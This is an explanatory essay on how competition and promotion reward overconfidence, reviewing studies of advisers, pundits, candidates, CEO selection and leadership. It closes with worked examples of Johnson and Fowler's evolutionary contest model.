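The escalation depends on *c*, the business that advisers lose when clients discover their mistakes. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) studied how this loss changes with the information clients have. They gave 184 people, mostly students, the same weight-guessing task and assigned each one a fictional adviser. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average, and cautious ones 30%. Some advisers of each kind were right about the first five photographs, and others were wrong about all five. Participants learned the true weight after each photograph.

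With this free and clear feedback, confidence hurt advisers who were wrong. On a five-point scale, participants rated the credibility of inaccurate advisers at 2.23 if they were confident and 2.84 if they were cautious. Accurate advisers gained a little from confidence (4.00 against 3.67). Participants also moved their own estimates further towards the advice of accurate advisers than that of inaccurate ones, and confidence had no detectable effect on how far they moved.

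In a second experiment, 377 people got free feedback, no feedback, or the option of buying it. Feedback on one photograph cost a lottery ticket, half the maximum a participant could earn from that photograph. The table shows how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's.

| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Cautious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% (difference not significant) |
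| None | 93% | 60% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |

Confident advisers had more influence when people couldn't check their advice or had to pay to check it. When feedback was for sale, 35% of people with a confident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 53% of people with a cautious one, so a confident adviser's mistakes were less likely to be discovered. Among people who never bought feedback, confident advisers moved estimates about twice as far as cautious ones (83% against 42%). Among buyers, confidence made no difference, but they chose to check, so they may have been warier to begin with.

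Participants rated a confident, accurate adviser as less credible when they knew nothing about his record (3.54) than when they knew it (4.41), but they followed his advice about equally far in both cases.

Sah and colleagues set each adviser's confidence and accuracy, so their experiments are good evidence about how clients react. They don't test whether competition makes advisers more confident, because the advisers were fictional and had no rivals. Each adviser was also either right about all five photographs or wrong about all five, which made them easy to judge. Radzevick and Moore's buyers may have given less weight to past accuracy because their advisers' records were more mixed.

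### Advisers who are being ignored

An adviser with no clients has little to lose from a confident mistake. *Self-competence increases the willingness to pay for social influence* (Hertz, Tyropoulou and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which participants competed with a rival adviser for one client. Participants stated more confidence when the client was ignoring them and were more cautious when the client was following them. In terms of the example, *c* is small for an adviser with few clients and grows as she gains more. We therefore expect newcomers to exaggerate most, and established advisers to hold back until a newcomer starts taking their clients.

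Hertz and colleagues tested whether people would pay for influence. On each trial, participants glimpsed a grid of black and white squares that indicated which of two urns probably held a coin, then advised a client and said how sure they were. They could give up some of their earnings to make the client more likely to choose them next time. Most did so at least once, 39 of 49 people online and 38 of 49 in a laboratory. They were most likely to pay when they had given correct advice and the client had ignored it. They seem to have wanted recognition for being right more than a way to make up for mistakes.

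The researchers deducted money for only ten randomly chosen trials, so each online payment cost less than one cent on average. To check that people weren't paying just because they could, the researchers ran a version in which payment only let participants see whom the client had chosen. Most participants in that version never paid, but the overall pattern of payments did not differ significantly from the first two experiments. The client and the rival were also computer programs. These limits weaken the evidence that people spend money on influence, but the finding about stated confidence does not depend on that evidence.

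### Forecasters and pundits

Competition can encourage exaggeration even when everyone checks the results. In a 2007 model by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler, as summarised by Steve LeCompte, who reviews investment research, forecasters are rewarded for being accurate relative to their rivals, which makes it rational for them to state more extreme probabilities than they believe.

Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 70% chance of rain, and a prize goes to whoever's forecast is closer to what happens. If one honestly says 70%, the other can say 71% and win whenever it rains, which is 70% of the time. The first should then say 72%, and so on until both say 100%. Each still wins half the time on average, as if both had been honest, but the public is now told that rain is certain when there is a 30% chance it will stay dry. Paying each forecaster for her own accuracy would remove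 this incentive, because the other's forecast would no longer affect her pay.

Experts also have reason to avoid admitting that they don't know. In a model by Backus and Little (2018), incompetent experts are more likely to lack an answer, so admitting uncertainty damages an expert's reputation. Checking experts' answers is never enough to make them honest in the model, because a guess might turn out to be right, whereas saying "I don't know" immediately makes an expert look less competent. There is more room for honesty when the model accounts for the problem's difficulty, presumably because clients have less reason to blame an expert for not answering a question they know is very hard.

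In 2009, *New Scientist* used Moore's experiments to explain why media pundits who had failed to predict the financial crisis were still being paid, according to Marketplace's *It's not what you say* (2009). The explanation is plausible, but the experiments involved volunteers guessing weights, and pundits may keep their jobs because they are entertaining or well known. A study that tracked how many followers people gained after making predictions gives more direct evidence. Accuracy increased followers slightly, and confidence had nearly three times as strong an effect, according to Isegoria's blog post *When Confidence Trumps Competence*. The study did not assign anyone to be confident, so confident people might have attracted followers for other reasons, such as making more striking predictions.

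Some audiences limit the escalation, such as the reflective thinkers who distrusted very confident advisers in the study by Palmeira and Heath.

### Candidates for office

Moore and Bazerman (2022) argue in *Leadership & overconfidence* that elections can produce a "confidence arms race". Candidates know that self-assurance attracts voters, donors and volunteers, so each tries to sound surer than the others. If they all express complete confidence, voters can no longer use it to tell which candidates are competent. Candidates who want to be honest about their policies' drawbacks face a dilemma, especially against unscrupulous rivals.

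Moore and Bazerman cite an analysis by Harold Zullow and Martin Seligman, who coded the speeches of major-party candidates for US president. The more optimistic candidate won nine elections out of ten. If optimism made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would happen about 1% of the time. But Moore and Bazerman point out that candidates often have good reasons to be optimistic. A president running for re-election in a strong economy is likely both to sound hopeful and to win. Optimism about the country is also different from an inflated view of one's own ability, and the analysis does not show candidates becoming more confident in response to each other. The idea that rival politicians push each other's confidence up is therefore a reasonable inference from experiments on advice, but there is little direct evidence for it.

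Elections have features that should let candidates exaggerate with little risk. Candidates who show confidence through their manner or in vague slogans keep plausible deniability. Moore and Bazerman give the example of Joe Biden's "build back better", which was less risky than promising a specific rate of economic growth.

In several experiments, greater confidence did not improve performance, which weakens one possible defence of voters who choose confident leaders. Moore and Bazerman describe one in which researchers told some people they had done very well on a maths test and others they had done poorly. The two groups did about equally well on a second, equivalent test. Observers still bet money on the confident group, even though they knew the researchers had assigned confidence at random. Follow-up experiments on trivia, physical endurance and attention also found no benefit. These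 short tasks leave out some of what leaders do, and Moore and Bazerman accept that confidence can help by making people more persistent or by winning over those whose support they need.

### How overconfidence spreads within a group

Rivalry gives people a reason to express more confidence, but it need not change what they believe. Their beliefs may change, however, if they pick up confidence from the people around them. Cheng, Anderson and colleagues (2021) tested this in six studies of overplacement in *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*. Exposure to confident people might instead have made participants less confident, since people often respond to assertive behaviour by becoming more submissive.

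In the first study, 104 students guessed strangers' personalities from photographs and estimated how well they had done compared with other students. Each then spent 15 minutes on a similar task with a randomly assigned partner and estimated their original rank again. Partners' overplacement was not significantly correlated before they worked together (−0.12), but the correlation afterwards was 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). For every ten percentile points by which a partner had initially overplaced themselves, a person's own overplacement rose by about 1.5 points. The correlation could also reflect a shared experience, such as a pleasant conversation, that raised or lowered both partners' opinions of themselves.

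The second study involved no conversation. The researchers recruited 425 people at a Canadian university and showed most of them two weight guesses by a supposed earlier participant, along with her actual rank, around the 25th percentile. For one group, she had placed herself around the 90th percentile, and for another, she had judged her rank almost exactly. A third group saw the same photographs with no partner. Participants then made two guesses of their own and estimated their rank on each.

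| What participants saw | Average overplacement (percentile points) |
|---|---|
| Partner who overplaced herself | +15.1 |
| Partner who judged her rank accurately | −10.8 |
| No partner | −2.0 |

The 26-point difference between the first two groups is large (0.85 standard deviations), and it appeared even though participants could see that the overconfident partner was wrong about herself. Some of the difference may not reflect greater confidence, because a person who has just seen "91" on a scale from 1 to 99 may choose a higher number without thinking any better of herself. Accurate answers earned only a place in a $30 raffle, so participants had little reason to correct for this.

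In the third study, 255 new people saw real answers from participants in the second. Those whose partner had seen the overconfident person placed themselves 8.8 points higher than those whose partner had seen the accurate one (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 15.8). This indirect effect was about a third the size of the direct one. If it shrank by two-thirds again, the next person in the chain would gain only about three points. The effect is probably larger in an office, where people hear from the same confident colleagues every day, than in a chain of strangers who each see two answers.

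Cheng and colleagues also found that the effect lasted for days and carried over to an unrelated task, which makes it less likely that participants were only copying a number. They think people adopt confidence in general, whether or not it is justified. This could help explain why some organisations, such as the energy company Enron before its collapse, seem to be full of overconfident people. In an earlier study they cite, employees in banking and trading were more overconfident about their knowledge of finance than students preparing for the same careers. The employees may have learned this from colleagues, though the industry may also keep and reward people who arrived overconfident.

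In the sixth study, people became more overconfident after seeing overconfidence in a member of their own group, but not in an outsider. A trader might therefore pick up overconfidence from colleagues at her desk but not from traders at a rival bank. If traders at the two banks become more confident in response to each other, competition for clients is more likely to be the cause than imitation.

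## How promotion puts overconfident people in charge

Advisers and political candidates have to impress someone to get the job, but a manager inside a company can also rise because her results are good, even if nobody notices how confident she is. Promoting people on results may not protect against misplaced confidence, because results depend partly on luck and overconfident managers may take bigger gambles when they underestimate the risks.

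### How bigger gambles win promotion

Suppose ten equally able managers compete for one post, and the company promotes whoever has the best result. Each manager's result is drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0. Nine cautious managers have results with a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1. The tenth overrates her judgement and takes more risk, so her results have a standard deviation of 2.

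If all ten were cautious, each would come top 10% of the time. To find the overconfident manager's chance, let *z* be the number of standard deviations by which her result beats her average, so that the result itself is 2*z*. A cautious manager does worse than that with probability Φ(2*z*), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. All nine do worse with probability Φ(2*z*)⁹. Averaging over every possible *z*, weighted by its likelihood φ(*z*), gives

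P(she comes top) = ∫ φ(*z*) Φ(2*z*)⁹ d*z* ≈ 0.24

She therefore wins about 24% of the time, while each cautious manager wins about 8.5% of the time. She also comes last about 24% of the time, but this does her little harm if the company looks only at who came first.

Her advantage survives a good deal of bad judgement. The table shows what happens if her gambles also lower her average result.

| Her average result (everyone else's is 0) | Chance that she comes top |
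|---|---|
| 0 | 24% |
| −0.5 | 17% |
| −1 | 12% |

Even in the bottom row, where she is clearly the worst manager of the ten, she wins more often than she would if the company chose at random.

Judging managers on five years of results instead of one would not help the company choose among equally able people. Averaging shrinks everyone's spread in the same proportion, so the risk-taker still comes top 24% of the time. A longer record does make differences in ability easier to see, and it shows whose results vary most. A single extreme result can also help identify the risk-taker. If a manager scores 3, the probability that she is the risk-taker rises from 10% to about 62%, judging by that result alone. A board that sees a spectacular year should therefore ask how much risk the manager took to get it.

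The effect can build up over several promotions. If every group of ten contains one overconfident manager, about a quarter of those promoted will be overconfident. If a group of ten at the next level includes two overconfident managers, one of them is promoted about 43% of the time. This assumes that they stay overconfident as they rise, which researchers still dispute.

### Goel and Thakor's model

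*Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) models managers competing to replace a retiring chief executive. Some judge risk accurately, some are overconfident, and some have too little confidence. Overconfident managers underestimate risk, so they take more of it than they realise and are more likely to produce the highest payoff. In the model, a board that wants to maximise the company's value is more likely to promote an overconfident manager than an accurate one, even though overconfident chief executives sometimes make investments that destroy value.

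The board in this model has reason to rely on good results, because they are evidence of ability. If it cannot see how confident each manager is, it has no obvious way to discount them. Li and Tong point out in *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection* that the outcome depends on the board not knowing managers' confidence. Their model predicts that the board will fire a chief executive once it recognises that she is excessively overconfident, and that it will also fire one who is excessively diffident.

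The model can therefore explain why companies that do not want overconfident leaders still end up with them. Li and Tong extended the argument to boards that have fired a chief executive for overconfidence, and predicted that these boards would look for a successor who judges risk accurately.

### How companies replaced their chief executives

Li and Tong tested these predictions on 1,063 changes of chief executive between 1992 and 2010, of which 707 were retirements and 356 were departures they classed as forced. They inferred overconfidence from how executives handled their stock options, which give them the right to buy company shares at a fixed price. An executive's job and much of her wealth already depend on the company, so a cautious one will usually cash in her options once the share price is well above the fixed price. Li and Tong classed executives as overconfident if, at least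 twice, they kept options after the share price had reached double the fixed price.

By this measure, 23% of senior managers and 35.2% of chief executives were overconfident. If promotion alone produced the difference, companies must have promoted overconfident managers about 1.8 times as often as others.

The measure has a serious weakness, because nobody can hold options worth that much unless the share price has risen sharply. Many more managers can therefore look overconfident in a company whose shares have soared than in one whose shares have fallen, so the most useful comparison is between managers in the same companies. The table covers companies in which an overconfident chief executive left.

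| Share who were overconfident | Chief executive retired | Chief executive was forced out |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers | 49.5% | 43.4% |
| Successors from inside the company | 60.3% | 39.8% |
| Successors from outside | 45.8% | 18.4% |

After retirements, companies promoted overconfident managers disproportionately often, as Goel and Thakor's model predicts. Judging by the figures, these managers were promoted about one and a half times as often as their colleagues. A rising share price cannot easily explain the difference, because both groups held options in the same companies, though the people promoted may have worked there longer and held older, more valuable options.

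Li and Tong interpret the right-hand column as boards correcting their mistake, but the evidence for this is weaker. The difference between senior managers and inside successors in that column is not statistically significant. Companies that forced out their chief executives had also performed poorly on the stock market, which by itself would leave fewer people with valuable options. Li and Tong also classed a departure as forced if the chief executive left before the age of 59, had not died, and did not stay on the board, so some of these people may have left for better jobs.

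### Does power make people overconfident?

The job could also make chief executives more overconfident than other managers. Subordinates may hesitate to contradict them, and chief executives know from their appointment that a board thinks highly of them. If promotion did not depend on confidence, about one in six of the promoted managers who were not already overconfident would have to become so afterward to raise the overconfident share from 23% to 35.2%.

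The two explanations make different predictions about timing. If companies select overconfident people, chief executives should be more overconfident than their colleagues before they get the job. If power causes overconfidence, chief executives should become more overconfident after they are appointed, including those who got the job for other reasons, such as a founder's child who inherits the company. Their overconfidence might also fall after they leave.

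Li and Tong's main measure cannot separate these explanations because it counts what executives did with their options both before and after promotion. They acknowledge that people may handle options differently once in charge, when they face more pressure from investors. However, the results were similar when they judged inside successors only by their behaviour as senior managers. This supports selection, but it doesn't rule out that overconfidence also increases after promotion.

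Experiments can isolate the effect of power by putting people in charge at random and then measuring their confidence, but the reason participants are given for their roles could also affect it. In *The Downside of Looking Like a Leader*, which had a different purpose, Locke and Anderson (2015) randomly assigned students to be supervisors or subordinates but told them that the roles reflected their work history. If such supervisors became more confident, the cause could be either their power or the implied compliment. Telling half of them that a coin toss had decided the roles would separate the two effects.

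If companies select overconfident people, they can improve how they choose leaders. If power makes people overconfident, even a modest and accurate appointee will need colleagues who can challenge her.

### Becoming a leader and leading well

Researchers distinguish leadership emergence (whether others see someone as a leader) from leadership effectiveness (how well that person guides a group towards its goals). In *Narcissism and Leadership*, Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015) combined the results of many studies to see how narcissism relates to each. They studied ordinary narcissism, which falls short of a personality disorder but includes an inflated sense of one's own importance, a wish for admiration and a tendency to exploit others. One questionnaire for measuring it asks people to choose between liking to be the centre of attention and preferring to blend in with the crowd.

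Narcissistic people were more likely to emerge as leaders, but on average they were no more or less effective than other leaders. They rated themselves as more effective, while their supervisors, subordinates and peers did not. If a company asks managers to rate their own leadership, the narcissists will therefore look better than they would if it asked their colleagues.

Extraverts, who are outgoing, energetic and assertive, tend to become leaders, and narcissists are often extraverted. Once Grijalva and colleagues took extraversion into account, narcissism no longer made a difference to who became a leader. This fits the finding that people who talk more in groups are more likely to become leaders, and it suggests that an overconfident person who keeps quiet may gain little.

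Training the people who judge candidates may not solve the problem. In one study that Grijalva and colleagues describe, managers took part in a group discussion with no appointed leader, and experts with at least 20 hours of training in rating people still picked out the narcissists as leaders. Spending more time with people seems to help more. In another study, members of discussion groups at first described narcissists as "confident, entertaining, and physically attractive", but after several weeks of meetings they described them as hostile, arrogant and cold. A company that appoints a leader after a few interviews is relying mostly on first impressions.

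Grijalva and colleagues had expected narcissists to be worse leaders, because leaders need good relationships with the people who work for them. The average relationship between narcissism and effectiveness was zero, but the data followed a curve, in which leaders with moderate narcissism were most effective and those with very low or very high levels were less so. A straight line drawn through such a curve can be flat even though narcissism matters at both ends.

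Narcissism is broader than overconfidence because it includes entitlement and a lack of empathy. A person can also overrate her forecasts without wanting admiration, so these results are only indirect evidence about overconfident leaders. They do show that groups can reliably prefer a kind of leader who performs no better than the people they pass over.

### Overconfidence and the shortage of women leaders

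If promotion favours overconfident people, and men are more often overconfident, men will win more promotions than equally able women. Ronay, Maddux and von Hippel (2022), in *The Cocksure Conundrum*, review studies in which men were more overconfident than women in areas including academic achievement, trading, intelligence and general knowledge. In one study, 70% of men and 30% of women overestimated their work performance and professional skills. Women held fewer than 5% of chief executive positions in the United States and Europe, according to a 2018 source cited in the review.

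We can use the 70% and 30% figures to estimate how much of the shortage overconfidence might explain. Suppose a company employs equal numbers of equally able men and women and promotes overconfident people 1.8 times as often as others. Women would get about 44% of the promotions. Even if the company promoted only overconfident people at every level, women would still hold 30% of the top jobs. On these assumptions, overconfidence could explain part of the shortage, but other causes must account for most of it. People may discriminate directly, as the groups in Cornwall may have done when they chose women less often to represent them, although women scored no lower on the quiz.

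Ronay and colleagues offer an evolutionary explanation for the difference in confidence between men and women. Pregnancy and nursing limit how many children a woman can have, and mean that she loses a lot by choosing a poor partner. Women therefore evolved to be choosier, and men to compete harder for them. Some men had many children and others none, so a man had more to gain from a risky strategy that might raise his status. Like Dawson, they think overconfidence helped men advertise qualities that are hard to see. It would be less useful for exaggerating visible ones, such as looks.

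Overconfident men have been compared to a type of male fig wasp whose jaws are 50% larger than expected for its body size. These wasps get into fewer fights and mate more often than typical males, but they do badly when they have to fight. However, a wasp with oversized jaws is more like a man who bluffs than one who overrates himself, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether sincere overconfidence helped men.

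Researchers may also have found men more overconfident because they often tested people on traditionally masculine subjects. Ronay and colleagues reply that what matters is whether skill in a subject helps someone compete with rivals or attract a partner. They expect women to be more overconfident than men about some traits, such as empathy and attractiveness. As possible support, they note that women's ratings of their own looks match other people's ratings less closely than men's self-ratings do. But the match would also be weaker if women underrated themselves, so this doesn't show that women are overconfident about their looks.

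Social pressure could explain this difference instead, but Ronay and colleagues' argument about modern organisations doesn't depend on what causes the difference. They think features of ancestral life once kept overconfidence in check, and that social mobility and how accountability works in modern organisations make it harder to restrain. For example, a manager who changes companies every three years may leave before his biggest gambles fail.

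### When companies gain from overconfident leaders

Some overconfidence in a chief executive can be good for a company. Shareholders can spread their money across many companies, so they can accept a risky project with a good average return, but a chief executive whose career depends on one company may turn it down. In Goel and Thakor's model, overconfidence offsets this caution and raises the company's value, up to a point.

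Suppose shareholders would do best if the company invested $100 million in new projects. An accurate but cautious chief executive invests $80 million, and each point of overconfidence adds $20 million. An executive with one point of overconfidence invests exactly the right amount. One with two points invests $120 million, which is as far from the best amount as $80 million is. One with three points invests $140 million, and if the loss grows with the square of the error, the company loses four times as much as it would under the cautious executive.

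An overconfident chief executive misjudges risk, whereas someone who simply minds risk less still sees it accurately, so hiring that person would not have the same effect. In the model, the overconfident executive also spends too little on gathering information, presumably because she thinks she already knows enough.

Innovative companies may gain the most from overconfident leaders, since they depend on projects that usually fail. Li and Tong cite Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh, who argue that overconfident managers are better suited to such work. Li and Tong found that 45.3% of retiring chief executives in industries that spend heavily on research were overconfident, compared with 33.7% in other industries. Among those forced out, the percentages were almost the same, at 40.6% and 41.2%. Boards in innovative industries may be more willing to keep overconfident leaders until retirement. But share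 prices in these industries may also be more likely to double, which would make more of their executives look overconfident by this measure.

Companies with overconfident chief executives also had higher returns and faster sales growth, but their share prices were more volatile. The higher returns are weak evidence that overconfidence helps, because Li and Tong identified it partly by a rising share price. They review studies linking overconfident chief executives to excessive investment, more mergers and overoptimistic earnings forecasts. In their own data, investment fell significantly after companies forced out overconfident chief executives, but not after such executives retired. Boards may have corrected the problem, or struggling companies may cut spending whoever is in charge.

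### How a confident boss silences other people

Subordinates could limit the damage an overconfident leader does by telling her when she is wrong, but Locke and Anderson found that a confident manner makes them less likely to do so. In their first study, 43 pairs of students discussed how to solve a video store's problems. The student playing the supervisor would evaluate the other and decide how to divide any prize money. The more confident the supervisors looked and sounded, the less of the talking their subordinates did. Subordinates' confidence had no detectable effect on how much supervisors talked.

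In the second study, a research assistant played the supervisor and argued for the weakest of three job candidates. He used the same arguments each time, but with some participants he sat up straight, spoke fluently and looked them in the eye, and with others he slumped and hesitated. Each of the 69 participants had private information showing that the supervisor's candidate was the worst, such as a habit of arriving late to meetings. They could report that the pair was undecided, but 69% accepted the supervisor's choice when he seemed confident, compared with 42% when he seemed unsure.

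Participants found the confident supervisor both more competent and more threatening, but only his apparent competence explained why they contributed less. But they rated him after the discussion, so some may have justified giving in by deciding that he was competent. If the explanation is right, the appearance of competence that helps people win power also discourages others from correcting them once they have it.

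Locke and Anderson then tested whether a confident supervisor could avoid this by seeming open to other views. A professional actor played the supervisor with 75 students in Britain. In the open version, he turned towards the student, nodded while listening and began by asking what they thought. In the closed version, he turned away and offered to write down his own choice.

| Supervisor's manner | Participants who accepted his choice |
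|---|---|
| Confident and open | 94% |
| Confident and closed | 90% |
| Unsure and open | 70% |
| Unsure and closed | 65% |

Participants contributed more to the discussion when the confident supervisor seemed open, but they were no more likely to reject his choice. A manager who invites and receives many comments may therefore think her team agrees with her when it has only deferred to her.

These were students who had just met, and the supervisor never changed his mind, so colleagues who know their manager well may resist more. But the participants did have opinions of their own. In the second study, everyone privately wrote down a preferred candidate before the discussion, and 69 of the original 75 chose someone other than the supervisor's candidate. A company that collected written opinions before its most senior person spoke would see such disagreement.

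## The evolutionary model in which overconfidence wins contests

In the cases so far, overconfident people gain because others think they are capable or because their bigger gambles sometimes produce the best results. In 2011, the political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published a mathematical model in *Nature* in which overconfident people gain by claiming prizes that people who judge their own strength accurately would leave alone. Nobody in the model admires the overconfident or mistakes their confidence for strength.

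In the model, members of a population compete in pairs over many generations, and the types that earn more become more common. This selection can work through genes or through people copying whoever does well, since the arithmetic is the same. Johnson told National Geographic that the model "captures a lot of types of human competition", giving court cases and territorial disputes as examples.

### The rules of the contest

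Two people come across a prize worth *r*, and each decides whether to claim it. If neither does, neither gets it. If only one does, she takes it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses *c*, and the stronger one takes the prize, so the winner ends up with *r* − *c* and the loser with −*c*.

Each person has a capability θ, her real strength. Her advantage *a* is her capability minus her rival's, so she would win a fight whenever *a* is above zero. But she does not know *a*, because she can misjudge both capabilities. She is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate her rival's capability by a perception error ε. She believes her own capability is θ + *k*, where *k* is her bias. She is overconfident if *k* is above zero, underconfident if it is below zero, and unbiased if it is zero.

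She claims the prize if she believes she is the stronger of the two, which happens when

*a* + *k* > error

where the error is either +ε or −ε. Her rival follows the same rule with his own bias and his own error. Perception errors cancel out over many meetings, but a bias pushes her decisions in the same direction every time.

In evolutionary models, fitness is how well a type does at leaving copies of itself, and here it depends on what the person earns. Her expected fitness is

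E(f) = *p*W(*r* − *c*) + *p*L(−*c*) + *p*O(*r*)

where *p*W is the probability that she fights and wins, *p*L the probability that she fights and loses, and *p*O the probability that she takes the prize unopposed. Overconfidence raises all three. It pays if the extra prizes are worth more than the extra fights cost.

The rule for claiming leaves out the value of the prize (*r*) and the cost of a fight (*c*). A person who thinks she is slightly stronger will claim a prize even when it isn't worth fighting for, and one who thinks she is slightly weaker will pass up even a very valuable prize.

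### Four meetings with an accurate rival

A small example, which follows Johnson and Fowler's rules but does not come from their paper, shows where the gain comes from. The prize is worth 2, a fight costs 1 and the perception error is 0.5. A woman meets an unbiased rival four times, and her advantage in strength is +0.7, +0.3, −0.3 and −0.7, all equally likely. The example omits bigger mismatches because a bias of 0.5 makes no difference when one person is stronger by more than 1.

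| Her advantage | How often her rival claims | If she is unbiased: claims | Earns | If she is overconfident (*k* = 0.5): claims | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.7 | Never | Always | 2 | Always | 2 |
| +0.3 | Half the time | Half the time | 0.75 | Always | 1.5 |
| −0.3 | Half the time | Half the time | 0.25 | Half the time | 0.25 |
| −0.7 | Always | Never | 0 | Half the time | −0.5 |
| Total | | | 3 | | 3.25 |

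When she is stronger by 0.3 and has no bias, she claims the prize only if her error makes the rival look weak, which happens half the time. He also claims half the time. In a quarter of meetings both claim and she wins the fight, which is worth 1 to her. In another quarter only she claims, which is worth 2. Her average payoff is 0.75. If she is overconfident, she always claims and averages 1.5, twice as much.

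Overconfidence hurts her when she is weaker by 0.7. An unbiased person would see that she was outmatched, whichever way she erred. The overconfident one sometimes thinks she can win and makes a claim, but her much stronger rival always claims too and beats her. When she is weaker by only 0.3, her bias does not change how often she claims.

Averaged over the four meetings, overconfidence doubles her chance of fighting and winning, from 6.25% to 12.5%, but triples her chance of fighting and losing, from 6.25% to 18.75%. She makes up for the lost fights by taking the prize unopposed in 43.75% of meetings, up from 37.5%.

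For any prize and cost, overconfidence adds *r*/2 − *c*/4 in the meeting where she is slightly stronger and subtracts *c*/2 in the one where she is much weaker. The total gain is

*r*/2 − 3*c*/4

which is positive only when *r*/*c* is above 3/2. This is the threshold in Johnson and Fowler's paper. If the prize were worth 1 and not 2, she would lose 0.25 by being overconfident.

### Which level of confidence can last

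An overconfident person may do well among unbiased people but badly once everyone is overconfident, because her rivals will no longer hold back. Biologists therefore look for an evolutionarily stable strategy, which Jones (2008) defines in *Evolutionary Game Theory* as one that a rare mutant cannot invade once nearly everyone has adopted it. In the example, we can find the stable strategies by adding up what each type earns over the four meetings against each type of rival. The underconfident people in the table have a bias of −0.5.

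| Type | Against overconfident rivals | Against unbiased rivals | Against underconfident rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 2*r* − 2*c* | 2.25*r* − 1.25*c* | 2.5*r* − 0.5*c* |
| Unbiased | 1.5*r* − 1.25*c* | 1.75*r* − 0.5*c* | 1.75*r* − 0.25*c* |
| Underconfident | *r* − 0.5*c* | *r* − 0.25*c* | *r* |

A type is stable if it earns the most in the column for rivals of its own type. This depends on the prize-to-cost ratio.

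When *r*/*c* is above 3/2, overconfident people earn the most whoever their rivals are, so the whole population becomes overconfident. When it is between 1/3 and 3/2, an unbiased population is stable. When it is below 1/3, underconfident people earn the most against every type of rival, and the population becomes underconfident.

The last case favors underconfidence, although the paper is known for explaining overconfidence. Suppose two drivers want the same parking space, which is worth a quarter of the harm a quarrel over it would do. In a population of underconfident drivers, each earns 0.25 over the four meetings (with *c* set to 1). An unbiased newcomer would earn about 0.19 and an overconfident one about 0.13. Drivers who think they are weaker than they are do best because they never get into a quarrel they would lose.

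In the stable overconfident and underconfident populations, the bias is exactly as large as the perception error, ε. Someone with a bias of +ε claims whenever she is stronger than her rival, because her bias offsets even the worst mistake she can make about the rival's strength. She therefore never misses a prize she could have won, and more bias would only add claims against stronger rivals. Someone with a bias of −ε never claims when she is weaker, so she never loses a fight, but she gives up many prizes. Missing a prize is the worse mistake when prizes are large, and fighting over one is worse when they are small.

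Between 1/3 and 3/2, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident people can also form. Each type does well when the other is common, because underconfident people seldom oppose overconfident ones, while overconfident people keep fighting each other. In the example, unbiased people could eventually replace such a mixture, but that depends on all four meetings being equally likely. If close matches are more common than lopsided ones, both types in the mixture do slightly better than an unbiased newcomer, so the mixture can last. A population with the same prizes and costs could therefore end up either unbiased or divided, depending on how it started.

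### Why richer prizes bring more fights

In many models of bargaining, people fight more when they know less about each other. In this model they also fight more when the prize is worth more, although nobody considers its value before deciding. This happens because selection makes overconfident people more common when the prize is richer, and overconfident people claim more often. The table shows what happens in the example when everyone has the same bias.

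| Population | Meetings that end in a fight | Meetings in which nobody claims the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 0% | 50% |
| Unbiased | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Overconfident | 50% | 0% |

If the prize-to-cost ratio in an unbiased population rises from 1 to 2, overconfident people take over and fights become four times as common. This shift may take many generations if people inherit their bias, but could happen much faster if they copy successful rivals.

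The extra fights make everyone worse off. When the prize is worth 2 and a fight takes 1 from each side, members of an overconfident population earn 0.5 per meeting, and members of an unbiased one earn 0.75. An unbiased person among overconfident rivals would earn even less, about 0.44, so nobody can escape the problem by judging herself accurately. Competing advisers face the same problem when they exaggerate to win clients.

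The overconfident population does better than the unbiased one only when *r*/*c* is above 6. Its advantage is that it leaves no prize unclaimed. For example, if firms are slow to develop a valuable drug because each thinks a rival has a better chance, patients may be better off if the firms overrate themselves. When *r*/*c* is between 3/2 and 6, overconfidence spreads even though it leaves the average person poorer.

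### When the size of the error varies

People do not misjudge their rivals by the same amount every time, so Johnson and Fowler also considered normally distributed errors. With these errors, the model favors overconfidence when the prize is worth more than about 0.7 times the cost of a fight, down from 3/2 times.

The reason is clearest when errors are so large that they swamp real differences in strength. An unbiased person then claims about half the time, whoever she meets. If she becomes slightly more confident, she makes a few more claims, and these are as likely to be against weaker rivals as against stronger ones. Against a weaker rival, an extra claim is worth *r* − *c*/2, because she always gets the prize but has to fight for it half the time. Against a stronger one it is worth *r*/2 − *c*/2, because she gets the prize only if he holds back. The average is

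3*r*/4 − *c*/2

which is positive when *r*/*c* is above 2/3. If errors are instead small compared with the differences in strength between people, the same kind of calculation gives a threshold of 4/5. The figure of about 0.7 lies between the two.

With errors of a single size, a bias of 0.5 added claims only in meetings where the woman was slightly stronger or much weaker. With normally distributed errors, she makes some of the extra claims when she is only slightly weaker. Her rival often holds back in those meetings, which makes overconfidence less harmful to her.

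With normally distributed errors, an unbiased population is stable only if the prize-to-cost ratio is exactly at the threshold. Above it, slightly overconfident people always do better, and below it, slightly underconfident people do. If errors are all the same size, an unbiased population is stable over a wide range of prizes, because a small bias in either direction reduces earnings.

The table gives the stable bias at different ratios, in standard deviations of the errors. These values follow from the model's rules when errors are small compared with the differences in strength.

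| Prize-to-cost ratio (*r*/*c*) | Stable bias, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| About 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 |
| About 2 | +0.5 |
| About 5 | +1 |

The stable bias is a multiple of the error, so it doubles if people become twice as bad at judging each other. Where prizes are small, more uncertainty makes people more underconfident. A person who could judge her rivals perfectly would gain nothing from bias, since she would claim the prize exactly when she was stronger and her rival would give way. The model therefore predicts the most extreme self-assessments where people know least about their competitors, as when a company enters a new market, and the most accurate where they know each other well, as at a chess club that publishes its members' ratings.

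### Cheaper victories and a third contender

Both people in a fight pay the same cost in the basic model, but winners often pay less than losers. A company that wins a lawsuit may recover its legal fees, for example, and an army that wins a battle usually loses fewer soldiers. Let *w* be the winner's cost as a share of the loser's. In the example with four meetings, the threshold for overconfidence becomes

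*r*/*c* > 1 + *w*/2

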